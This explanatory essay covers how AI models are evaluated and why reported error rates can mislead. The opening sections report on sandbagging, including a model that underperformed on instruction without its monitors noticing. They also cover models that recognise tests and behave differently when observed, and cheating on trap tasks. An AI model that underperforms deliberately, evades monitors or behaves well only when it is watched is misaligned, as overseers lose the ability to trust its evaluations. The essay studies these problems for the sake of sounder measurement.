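A test for a dangerous ability can include the right task and still miss the ability if the evaluators write poor prompts, allow too few attempts or leave out tools that a determined user would have. A low score then shows what these evaluators achieved with the model, and others might achieve more. Training can also hide an ability. OpenAI's safety report for Astra, in a passage quoted in *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, notes that models trained to refuse some requests can score below their real ability on tests that include such requests.

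A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report covers models that lower their scores on a person's instructions or on their own initiative. A model might do so to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform to test whether its monitors would notice. Astra appeared able to do so without detection, even by monitors built to look for sandbagging. This shows that the model can underperform undetected when told to, but it is no evidence that the model underperforms without instructions. If the monitors flag nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that a low score was unintentional. OpenAI adds that a model's actions alone may not reveal whether a poor result was intentional.

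Evaluators can try harder to draw out the ability being tested, using better prompts, more attempts or extra training on the task. If the score rises sharply, the original test missed some of what the model can do. If the score stays the same, the model is more likely to lack the ability, although a model that consistently underperformed would produce the same result.

### Models that recognize a test

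A failure may also be common in use but rare in testing because the model behaves differently when something indicates a test. Suppose 1% of questions can trigger the milligram fault, and those questions trigger it half the time in use but only once in 200 times under test. The chance that 1,000 test questions reveal the fault then falls from 98% to 4%, while the model still gives 5,000 wrong answers per million questions in use.

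A model can behave differently in tests than in use without intending to deceive anyone. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes incidental dependence, where a model has picked up regularities of test questions, from strategic dependence, where it pursues different aims in different settings. The two look identical within the test. Any feature that tends to differ between tests and use, such as tidier wording, can trigger either one.

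In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. A year later, Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest. Given these rates and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an earlier case in which the outside evaluator of a frontier model declined to assess its alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated too often for the results to be reliable.

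Such counts include only recognition that a model puts into words. Heidari and colleagues looked for recognition in the internal activity of six openly available models. They measured the difference in activity between prompts that announced a real user and prompts that announced an evaluator, then used it to sort ordinary chats from benchmark questions. In every model, the signal at the best layer put a randomly chosen chat and benchmark question in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on one benchmark contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs contained one.

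This shows that the models represent something that differs between chats and benchmarks, which could partly be style or subject matter. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which evaluators ask the model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. They also count how often the model suggests, without being asked, that it may be in a test. A high score on the question shows that a model can tell tests from real use, but not that it acts on the difference.

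### How much recognition changes behavior

The clearest measurements come from keeping a task the same and changing only the signs that it is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, both with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

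The Fable 5.2 result suggests that low failure rates on such traps can mislead. The model hardly cheated in most of peralice's other trap environments, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls all of it tentative.

Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion, though the effects are smaller. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehavior increased modestly, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model remark less on being tested and misbehave more. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more than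 earlier models, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

In other studies the effect was small or absent. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%. A compliance gap is the difference in how often a model goes along with requests depending on whether the setting suggests that someone is observing it.

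OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks taken from its employees' past use of Codex, its programming tool. Each model continued the same conversations with simulated tools, and a monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a reduction of 53%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, but this difference doesn't explain the improvement, because the reduction was 57% when OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model showed awareness. Astra could still have behaved better because it recognized the simulation without saying so in its reasoning. There were also so few flags that, allowing for chance alone, the original 53% reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%.

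Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published in November. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real Codex use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and at most 23.5% of real ones.

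The model's success apparently depended on the purpose it attributed to the test. When its reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respect for warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for such an instruction. Hsu and Arnesen note that they could match test tasks to real ones only approximately. The runs with a wrong guess may also have been harder for other reasons.

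*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* provides evidence from one open model that a model's behavior depends on what it guesses a test is for. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as a test of its limits. The researchers then inserted statements about the test's purpose into reasoning that had not mentioned one, and 10 of the 11 statements shifted compliance in the predicted direction.

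Knowing how often a model recognizes a test is therefore not enough to correct a failure rate. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In that report, 43% of audit transcripts scored high for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but there is little evidence to show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

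A cautious evaluator could ignore every run in which the model seemed to recognize the test. If the model had answered all of the company's 1,000 questions correctly but seemed to recognize the test in half of them, the rule of three would apply to the other 500, and the upper limit on the error rate would rise from 0.3% to 0.6%. This works only if the remaining questions resemble real ones. If the questions most likely to cause a failure are also the most artificial, ignoring them removes the best evidence and leaves mostly easy questions.

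Running each task with and without signs of a test gives a direct estimate of their effect, but these experiments also need enough runs to detect it. About 30 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on Fable 5.2. Having the same chance of detecting a real difference as small as Fable 5.1's four points would take about 2,400 runs of each, so a small experiment that finds no effect does not show that there is none.

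## When the test no longer represents use

Test results may not carry over to use even when the model does not recognize the test. Any estimate from a sample depends on the assumptions that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in use, and that the test did not influence the model. If either assumption is false, the error rate in use can lie far outside the confidence interval.

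### A second ImageNet

For about a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on the same test images from two collections of labeled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each collection, following the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period and gave paid workers the original labeling instructions.

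Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet classifier dropped from 82.9% (95% interval 82.5% to 83.2%) to 72.2%. The best CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%.

Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

old test error − new test error = (old test error − error on the old population) + (error on the old population − error on the new population) + (error on the new population − new test error)

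The first part, the adaptivity gap, comes from fitting models to the old test images. The second comes from a difference between the two populations, and the third is chance. Chance can't explain the ImageNet result, because with 10,000 new images it accounts for about one percentage point. If years of tuning had fitted the classifiers to the old images, the later ones should have lost the most accuracy. They generally lost less, and the ranking hardly changed.

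Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, they reproduced the original accuracies almost exactly. So a difference in image selection moved the error rate by more than ten points, even though the researchers had carefully tried to avoid one. The old scores were good for choosing between classifiers but bad for predicting how often any of them would be wrong.

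### Reweighting for a new mix of inputs

Inputs also change for ordinary reasons. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives examples from medicine: a hospital replaces its record software, wealthier patients move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis prompts many people to ask about a rare disease.

If only the mix of inputs changes, an evaluator can reweight the results, as in the earlier example of two customer groups. For example, if the company's 1,000 test questions covered two topics, one of them tax, and tax questions become four times as common after release, the evaluator can give the tax results more weight.

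| Topic | Test questions | Wrong answers | Error rate | Share of questions in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 900 | 9 | 1% | 60% |
| Tax | 100 | 11 | 11% | 40% |

The expected error rate in use is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11% = 5%, or 50,000 wrong answers in the million instead of 20,000. The margin of error grows from 0.87 points to about 2.5, because the estimate now depends mostly on 100 tax questions.

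Reweighting by input works under two conditions: the later inputs must all be of kinds that could have appeared in the test, and the right answer to a given input must not have changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) states these conditions formally.

Suppose 10% of the new questions are in Portuguese and the test had none. The weight for Portuguese would be 0.1 divided by zero. If the other 90% have an error rate of 5%, the overall rate could be anything from 4.5%, if every Portuguese answer is right, to 14.5%, if every one is wrong.

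The mix of questions within a group can also change without the evaluator noticing. Suppose 80 of the 100 tax questions came from employees, with 4 wrong answers, and 20 from self-employed people, with 7 wrong. If half of the later tax questions come from self-employed people, the tax error rate is 20% and the overall rate is 8.6%, but an evaluator who reweights by topic alone still estimates an overall rate of 5%. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that adjusting only for observable differences may leave estimates too optimistic in this way.

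### Estimating accuracy without labels

A company that has deployed a model can collect many questions and answers, but few of the answers have been checked for correctness. There are several methods for estimating accuracy without those checks.

Garg and colleagues estimate the error rate in use from the model's confidence. In the running example, 2% of the test answers were wrong, so the evaluator finds the confidence level that 2% of test answers fall below. If 5% of answers in use fall below that level, the estimated error rate is 5%.

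Another method trains two models on the same data with different random settings and estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which they disagree. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the image and text classifiers that Garg and colleagues tested. BREEDS is a set of tests in which the new images can show kinds of object missing from the training data, such as a new breed of dog.

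| Change in inputs | Confidence threshold | Disagreement of two models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photos | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Amazon product reviews | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| BREEDS, same kinds of object | 4.2 to 10.3 | 9.9 to 16.6 |
| BREEDS, new kinds of object | 6.6 to 18.3 | 20.6 to 29.6 |

The threshold method is impressive on the first two rows. But its typical estimation error of 0.8 points, which is small for a classifier that is wrong on a quarter of images, would be large for a model with an error rate of 2%. The method also does worst on new kinds of input, where reweighting fails too.

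Disagreement goes wrong when models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong on a share p of inputs. On a fraction s of those errors they give the same wrong answer, and their other errors fall on different inputs. Then

disagreement = 2p(1 − s)

The rate at which the models disagree equals their error rate only if they share exactly half their errors. If each model's true error rate is 5%, they disagree on 10% of inputs when they share no errors, and on 1% when they share nine-tenths of them.

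Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The agreement percentages suggest that disagreement between good models will understate their error rate, but they don't measure s directly because they leave out questions that only one model missed.

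A more refined method uses many models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when the accuracies of many neural networks on old and new inputs lie along a straight line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree lie along nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels for the new inputs, so an evaluator can use the agreement line to predict accuracy on them. The paper doesn't claim that this always works, but an evaluator can at least check whether the agreement rates form a line.

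Ranking models requires less information than estimating their error rates. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models at several hospitals without using labels from those hospitals, and reports a rank correlation with true performance of up to 0.943. At that value, the ranking differs from the true one only in the order of two adjacent models. A hospital could choose a model this way and still not know its error rate.

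No method can work for every change. Suppose 5% of the company's questions ask how long customers have to return a product, and the model correctly answers 30 days. The company then cuts the period to 14 days without updating the model. The questions, the answers, the model's confidence and its agreement with other models all stay the same, but the error rate rises from 2% to 7%. Any method that relies only on these gives the same estimate before and after the change.

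Garg and colleagues prove that labeled old data and unlabeled new data determine a model's accuracy on the new inputs only if assumptions about how the data changed leave just one possible rule for the right answers. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that collecting more unlabeled inputs doesn't help, because they show what people ask but not which answers are right.

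The choice of assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose a model sorts messages into urgent and routine. In a test where half the messages were urgent, it flagged 90% of the urgent ones and 30% of the routine ones, so it flagged 60% in all and was wrong on 20%. In use it flags only 36%. This has two standard explanations:

- Urgent messages have become rarer, but each kind looks as it did before. A 36% flag rate then implies that 10% of messages are urgent, and the model is wrong on 28%.
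- The mix of messages has changed, but a flagged message is as likely to be urgent as before. The model is then wrong on 25% of flagged messages and 12.5% of the others, or 17% overall.

An evaluator without labels can't tell which explanation is right. Reading even a few dozen of the flagged messages would help, since about 25% of them would be routine under one explanation and 75% under the other.

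### Test questions in the training data

Contamination also makes a test unrepresentative of use, because the model was trained on the test questions or their answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows an extreme case in which GPT-2, a small and old model, got strong leaderboard scores after training on public test sets, but lacked the general ability that such scores suggest.

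Developers seldom publish their training data, so evaluators look for signs of contamination in a model's behavior:

- The model finds the test text unusually predictable. Ordinary text can also be predictable, so this is weak evidence.
- The model fills in a hidden part of a question. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, hid answer options or words from 513 questions, and 72.5% of the questions produced signs of memorization in an audit of six models that included GPT-4o. Some hidden parts may be guessable from the rest.
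- The model gives the old answer to a question that has changed. *LastingBench* (2025) rewrote questions to contradict the originals, and Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of those from one benchmark.
- The model writes out other test questions that nobody showed it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained as assistants, for the last sign. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a typing error in one, and 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

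Even this test gives some false alarms. All four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of one benchmark whose questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model could produce one from the other. The test can also miss questions that a model has learned but does not recite.

The paper then recalculated each score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four. But the new figure does not estimate ERNIE's accuracy on fresh questions, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorized. On GSM8K, the recalculation cut ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%. The published figures imply that it answered about 92% of the leaked problems and 86% of the others correctly. Unless it had also memorized many of the others, its accuracy on new problems of this kind is probably much closer to 86%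 than to 17%.

Fresh questions give a more direct measure. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did for language models roughly what Recht and colleagues had done for image classifiers. A language model turned each benchmark problem into a template, one program that picks new numbers and names, and another that calculates the answer. Experts checked 209 of the new problems and found no errors, which by the rule of three puts the error rate of the new answer key below about 1.4%.

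On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 84.5% on the originals to 70.3% on the rewritten versions, and every model did worse. The drop was about half as large on the 2025 problems, which had circulated for less time. Accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K, which is widely known but easy, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less widely known. Rewriting alone therefore doesn't seem to make problems harder, and familiarity better explains the drop on AIME.

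The size of the drop is less certain than the agreement among 16 models suggests, because they all answered versions of the same 30 problems. The published intervals account for differences between models but not for the choice of problems.

Programming agents show gaps of a similar size. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a comparison on 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had slightly changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the changed ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% and 62.5%. Some changes may have made the tasks harder, and this comparison has no equivalent of Beyond-AIME to rule that out.

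Publishing a benchmark doesn't always inflate scores. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on public and private questions from the same benchmark. The two sets of results correlated closely (about 0.97), and no configuration did noticeably better on the public questions. But the benchmark was new, so there had probably been little time for models to be trained on the public questions.

### Choosing the best of many versions

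A test can shape a model even if none of its questions enter the training data. Suppose a company tries several versions of its model on the same 1,000 questions and releases the one with the fewest failures. If every version has a true error rate of 2% and failures are independent, binomial probabilities give the released version's average test result.

| Versions tried | Failures of the best version | Apparent error rate |
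|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.0% |

For the version with the lowest test error out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval would typically be 0.5% to 1.8%, which excludes the true rate of 2%. The company would expect 10,000 wrong answers in a million and get 20,000.

The table overstates the bias for versions that resemble each other. If they all fail on the same questions, none can win by luck. And if some versions really are better, part of the winner's lead is real. The company can find out how much by testing the winner on 1,000 new questions, as long as it reports the result whatever it is. If it uses the new result to choose again, it needs a third set of questions.

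The bias is larger when developers study the failures. Suppose engineers look at the 20 wrong answers and add a rule for each that fixes only that question. The model now gets all 1,000 right, and the rule of three puts its error rate below 0.3%, although the true rate is still about 2%. A held-out set supports an estimate only if nobody has used its answers to build or choose the model. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* suggests that a decade of ordinary tuning can do surprisingly little harm, but its evidence comes from image classifiers, and developers of language models have more ways to fit a benchmark.

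### Sampling from real use

After release, the company can draw answers at random from its own service and grade them. The questions then cover the same topics as actual use, in the same proportions, including topics that nobody thought of. The model also can't have trained on questions that people have just written. The company doesn't need to reweight the results for the period it sampled.

A small sample is slow to show a change in the error rate. If the company grades 100 answers a week and raises an alarm at six failures, it has about a one in five chance each week of noticing that the rate has doubled from 2% to 4%. If it grades 1,000 answers a week and raises an alarm at 30 failures, the chance is about 95%.

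Customer complaints are no substitute for random sampling. If the company receives 400 justified complaints, it may have given 4,000 wrong answers and customers reported one in ten, or it may have given 20,000 and customers reported one in 50.

Someone also has to grade the sampled answers. If a model grades them, its false-fail and false-pass rates may be different on live questions than on the test questions, so people need to check some of its verdicts again.

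Later events sometimes show whether an output was right, but the output may have changed those events. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned maneuver or intervenes. If the monitor allows the maneuver, the recording shows what happened next. If it makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so their verdict depends on the simulation.

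The paper's main question is how much detail the records need. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and a coarse record counts failures without distinguishing the two. Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, to calculate how many correct decisions would justify 95% confidence in a given failure rate.

The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails, but after a single failure it can matter a great deal. In one example, the monitor failed once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An analysis that used the type of failure required about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that used only the coarse record.

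With weaker prior evidence, no number of correct decisions can restore confidence after a false alarm. Suppose the evaluator has evidence about the total failure rate but not about the rate of each type of failure. A good monitor might then never raise false alarms, so an evaluator who assumes the worst case concludes from a single false alarm that this monitor isn't good, and confidence falls to zero. A record that doesn't distinguish types of failure hides this, because a failure of unknown type could come from a good monitor or a bad one.

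These are worst cases with illustrative numbers, and the calculations assume that every verdict on the monitor was correct. The practical advice is still useful. A company should record the type of each error, and if it can't, it should calculate its confidence for every possible combination of types and report the lowest.

### After an update

Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant software updates, because test results from before an update describe the old version. Hatherley cites evidence that adding training data, even when meant to improve a model, can lower overall accuracy or worsen results for the group that already fared worst. Even changing the order of the training data can produce a noticeably different model.

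Many answers can change even when the error rate stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each fail 20 of the company's 1,000 questions, and only five failures are the same. The update has fixed 15 questions and broken 15 others, or about 15,000 newly wrong answers in a million. Users who had learned where the old version was unreliable would now look for errors in the wrong places. Hatherley describes studies in which people working with a model did much worse just after an update, until they had learned how the new version behaved.

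To see whether an update helped, a company can run the old and new versions of a model on the same questions and grade only the answers that changed, because identical answers can't affect the comparison. Some hospitals and other organizations update their own copies of a model on local data, and each of those copies needs its own test.

### The objection to withheld test sets

In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) go further and argue that there is "little statistical foundation for evaluating models using withheld test sets", meaning test inputs kept out of training. They write about image recognition in settings where safety matters, but the statistics apply to any model. Most test images come from the internet or whatever cameras are available, so they are not a random sample of the images a model will process in use.

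Their argument rests on a formula for the average squared error of an estimate from n inputs out of a population of N:

average squared error = (average of ρ²) × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation, across the population, between an input being in the test and the model getting it right. If easy inputs are more likely to be in the test, ρ is positive.

Even a tiny correlation can make an estimate badly wrong. If the company tests 1,000 of its million questions and the true error rate is 2%, the formula shows that a ρ of only about 0.0045 is enough for the test to find no failures. The evaluator can't detect the problem from the sample, because calculating ρ requires knowing how the model does on inputs outside the sample.

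Goldman and Tsotsos also calculate that with a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, a test of half the population, or 5 × 10¹⁹ images out of 10²⁰, is no better than a random sample of 100. This example is less persuasive because the 0.1 is an assumption, and by a bound in the same paper, the correlation for 1,000 questions out of a million can't exceed about 0.03. But the argument holds without the larger figure, since a correlation of 0.0045 already makes a test much less informative.

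Evaluators can't rely on weighting the test inputs to correct the estimate. Weighting requires knowing how the inputs were selected, and every input must have had some chance of selection. A picture that nobody has put on the internet has no chance of entering a test set collected there.

As with benchmark questions, the evaluator can address this problem by drawing the sample at random. If the company picks 1,000 questions at random from a log of a million, the average of ρ² is 1/(N − 1). The formula then reduces to p(1 − p)/n, the ordinary variance used to compute the standard error, apart from the factor 1 − n/N, which is almost 1. With random selection, the evaluator doesn't have to list every question that anyone could ask or understand what makes some of them hard.

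Goldman and Tsotsos accept this, and give the example of a hospital that tests a model on every X-ray it took in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, the result is a sound estimate of the model's error rate at that hospital. Applying the estimate to other hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar.

Their objection, like the earlier one to benchmark intervals, has little force against a random sample when the claim is only about the population sampled. They recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead. This can expose a ship detector that really detects water, but it doesn't show how often the detector will be wrong.

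## What an error rate says about a single answer

The company can get a sound error rate for its service by sampling its own log. But each customer has one answer and wants to know whether that one is right. If 2% of the million answers are wrong, an answer picked at random has a 98% chance of being right. Someone who has read the question has more information, which can change that probability a great deal.

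### One answer in several groups

Suppose a customer asks when a tax payment is due. The answer belongs to several groups, each with its own error rate.

| Group | Answers in the million | Wrong answers | Error rate | Expected number in a test of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Questions about tax | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 50 |
| Questions that ask for a date | 40,000 | 200 | 0.5% | 40 |
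| Tax questions that ask for a date | 1,000 | unknown | 0% to 20% | 1 |

The first three rates are all correct, but the same answer has a 98%, 90% or 99.5% chance of being right depending on which rate is used. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

Given the known rates, the error rate in the last row could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Only 200 answers to date questions are wrong, so at most 200 of the 1,000 tax dates are wrong. The rate would be 0% if all the errors in both groups fell on other questions.

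A common rule is to use the narrowest group that has reliable statistics. By this rule, an evaluator would use the 10% error rate for tax questions rather than the 2% rate for all questions. But the rule doesn't settle whether to use the rate for tax questions or the rate for questions about dates, because neither group contains the other. Narrower groups soon have too little data, since a test of 1,000 questions would contain about one about a tax date. The narrowest group is the question itself. If the model always answers it the same way, the error rate is either 0% or 100%, and the evaluator can find out which only by checking the answer.

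So the evaluator has to judge why the model fails. If it gets tax questions wrong because it learned rules that have since changed, it may have learned old deadlines too, and 10% is the better guide. If its tax errors are mostly mistakes in arithmetic, the chance that it gets a date wrong is probably below 10%.

### Calibration

The evaluator can also group answers by the model's stated confidence. A model is calibrated if that confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

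To measure it, the evaluator sorts graded answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of right answers. The company's 1,000 test answers, 20 of them wrong, might look like this:

| Average confidence in the bin | Answers | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 8 | 99.0% | 0 points |
| 96% | 150 | 5 | 96.7% | 0.7 points |
| 80% | 50 | 7 | 86.0% | 6 points |

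The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

Here it is 0.4 points. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 6 points, but that bin has only 50 answers, too few to show that the gap is real. When a model is usually right, its calibration error can be low even if its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad ones. For example, a model that was right 98% of the time and gave 98% as its confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of zero.

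In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured the calibration of LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, on 16 subjects from the exam benchmark MMLU. They used the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D as its confidence. The average calibration error ranged from 1% for high school biology to 7% for marketing, but at some confidence levels the gap between confidence and accuracy was large for most subjects. Earlier work they cite found that smaller models were poorly calibrated and larger ones well calibrated. LLaMA-13B is far weaker than current models, and later training can change a model's calibration, so these figures do not describe any model in use today, but they are a reason to measure calibration in each new one. They also concern probabilities inside the model. When a chatbot writes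 that it is "90% sure", that number is part of the generated text and may not match those probabilities.

A model can be well calibrated overall but overconfident on a subgroup of answers. Suppose the pattern in the top bin continues in use, so 800,000 answers carry 99% confidence and 8,000 of them are wrong. Suppose also that 40,000 of the 800,000 answers are about tax, and 3,600 of the tax answers are wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated at this confidence level, but its tax answers are right only 91% of the time. The 99% average doesn't reveal this because the other answers are right 99.4% of the time.

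### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a confidence attached. The evaluator chooses how often the set may miss the right answer, and the method makes the set large enough. For multiple-choice questions, Kumar and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when the model finds an option implausible. They use 1 minus the probability that the model gives the option.
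2. Collect n questions with known answers and calculate the score of the right answer to each. Statisticians call these questions the calibration set.
3. Choose the accepted miss rate α, and find the k-th smallest of the n scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new question, return every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 known questions and a miss rate of 10%, k is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set for a new question then includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, the set contains only the first. If the probabilities are 0.48, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.05, the set contains the first three.

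If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 known ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the right answer. This proof requires only that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so it holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated.

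In the experiments, the sets contained the right answer about 90% of the time when the known and new questions came from the same subject. When Kumar and colleagues set the threshold on high school computer science and applied it to business ethics, the figure fell to about 83%. An evaluator can't rely on the method to reveal such a change. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out that whether an uncertainty estimate rises on unfamiliar inputs depends on the method, and that most methods are calibrated only for inputs like those seen earlier.

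The 90% is also an average over questions. If 900 of 1,000 questions are easy and 100 are hard, a method whose sets always contain the right answer to the easy ones and never to the hard ones meets the guarantee exactly. The guarantee then doesn't help a customer with a hard question. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a calibration set of 99 questions, the true rate for the evaluator's particular threshold typically differs from 90% by about three points.

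A 90% guarantee for each question separately would be much better, but a theorem in statistics rules out a useful version of this without further assumptions. Suppose questions are so varied that the calibration set almost never includes the one the customer will ask. Suppose also that, for each question and whatever the population, a method guarantees a 90% chance that the options it returns include the right answer. Take any option, say C, and imagine a second population that differs from the real one only in that C is the right answer to the customer's question. The calibration set would almost always look the same in both populations, so the method would return the same options. The guarantee also holds in the second population, so those options must include C about 90% of the time. The same argument applies to A, B and D, so the method must return at least about 3.6 of the four options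 on average, which tells the customer almost nothing.

An evaluator can get around the theorem by assuming something about how questions are related, or by settling for a guarantee within a few chosen groups. The second approach needs a separate calibration set for each group. For a miss rate of 2%, a group with fewer than 49 known questions has no usable threshold, because k is then larger than n. The evaluator also has to choose the groups, as with a plain error rate.

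### Repeated sampling as a black-box score

Many developers don't reveal the probabilities that Kumar and colleagues used. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) replaces them with repeated sampling. The evaluator asks the model the same question perhaps ten times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and ranks the groups from largest to smallest. The question's score is the rank of the right answer, or infinity if the right answer never appears. The rest is ordinary conformal prediction, which produces a list of the model's most frequent answers.

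Mouzouni summarizes each model with a "reliability level":

reliability level = (number of checked questions whose most frequent answer is right) / (n + 1)

GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached 66.5% on MMLU. Although the title refers to agents, the experiments used single questions and answers.

If the most frequent answer were right for 980 of the company's 1,000 questions, the reliability level would be 980/1,001, or 97.9%. This is almost the same as the most frequent answer's accuracy of 98%, so it has the same limits as any other average when a customer wants to know about one answer.

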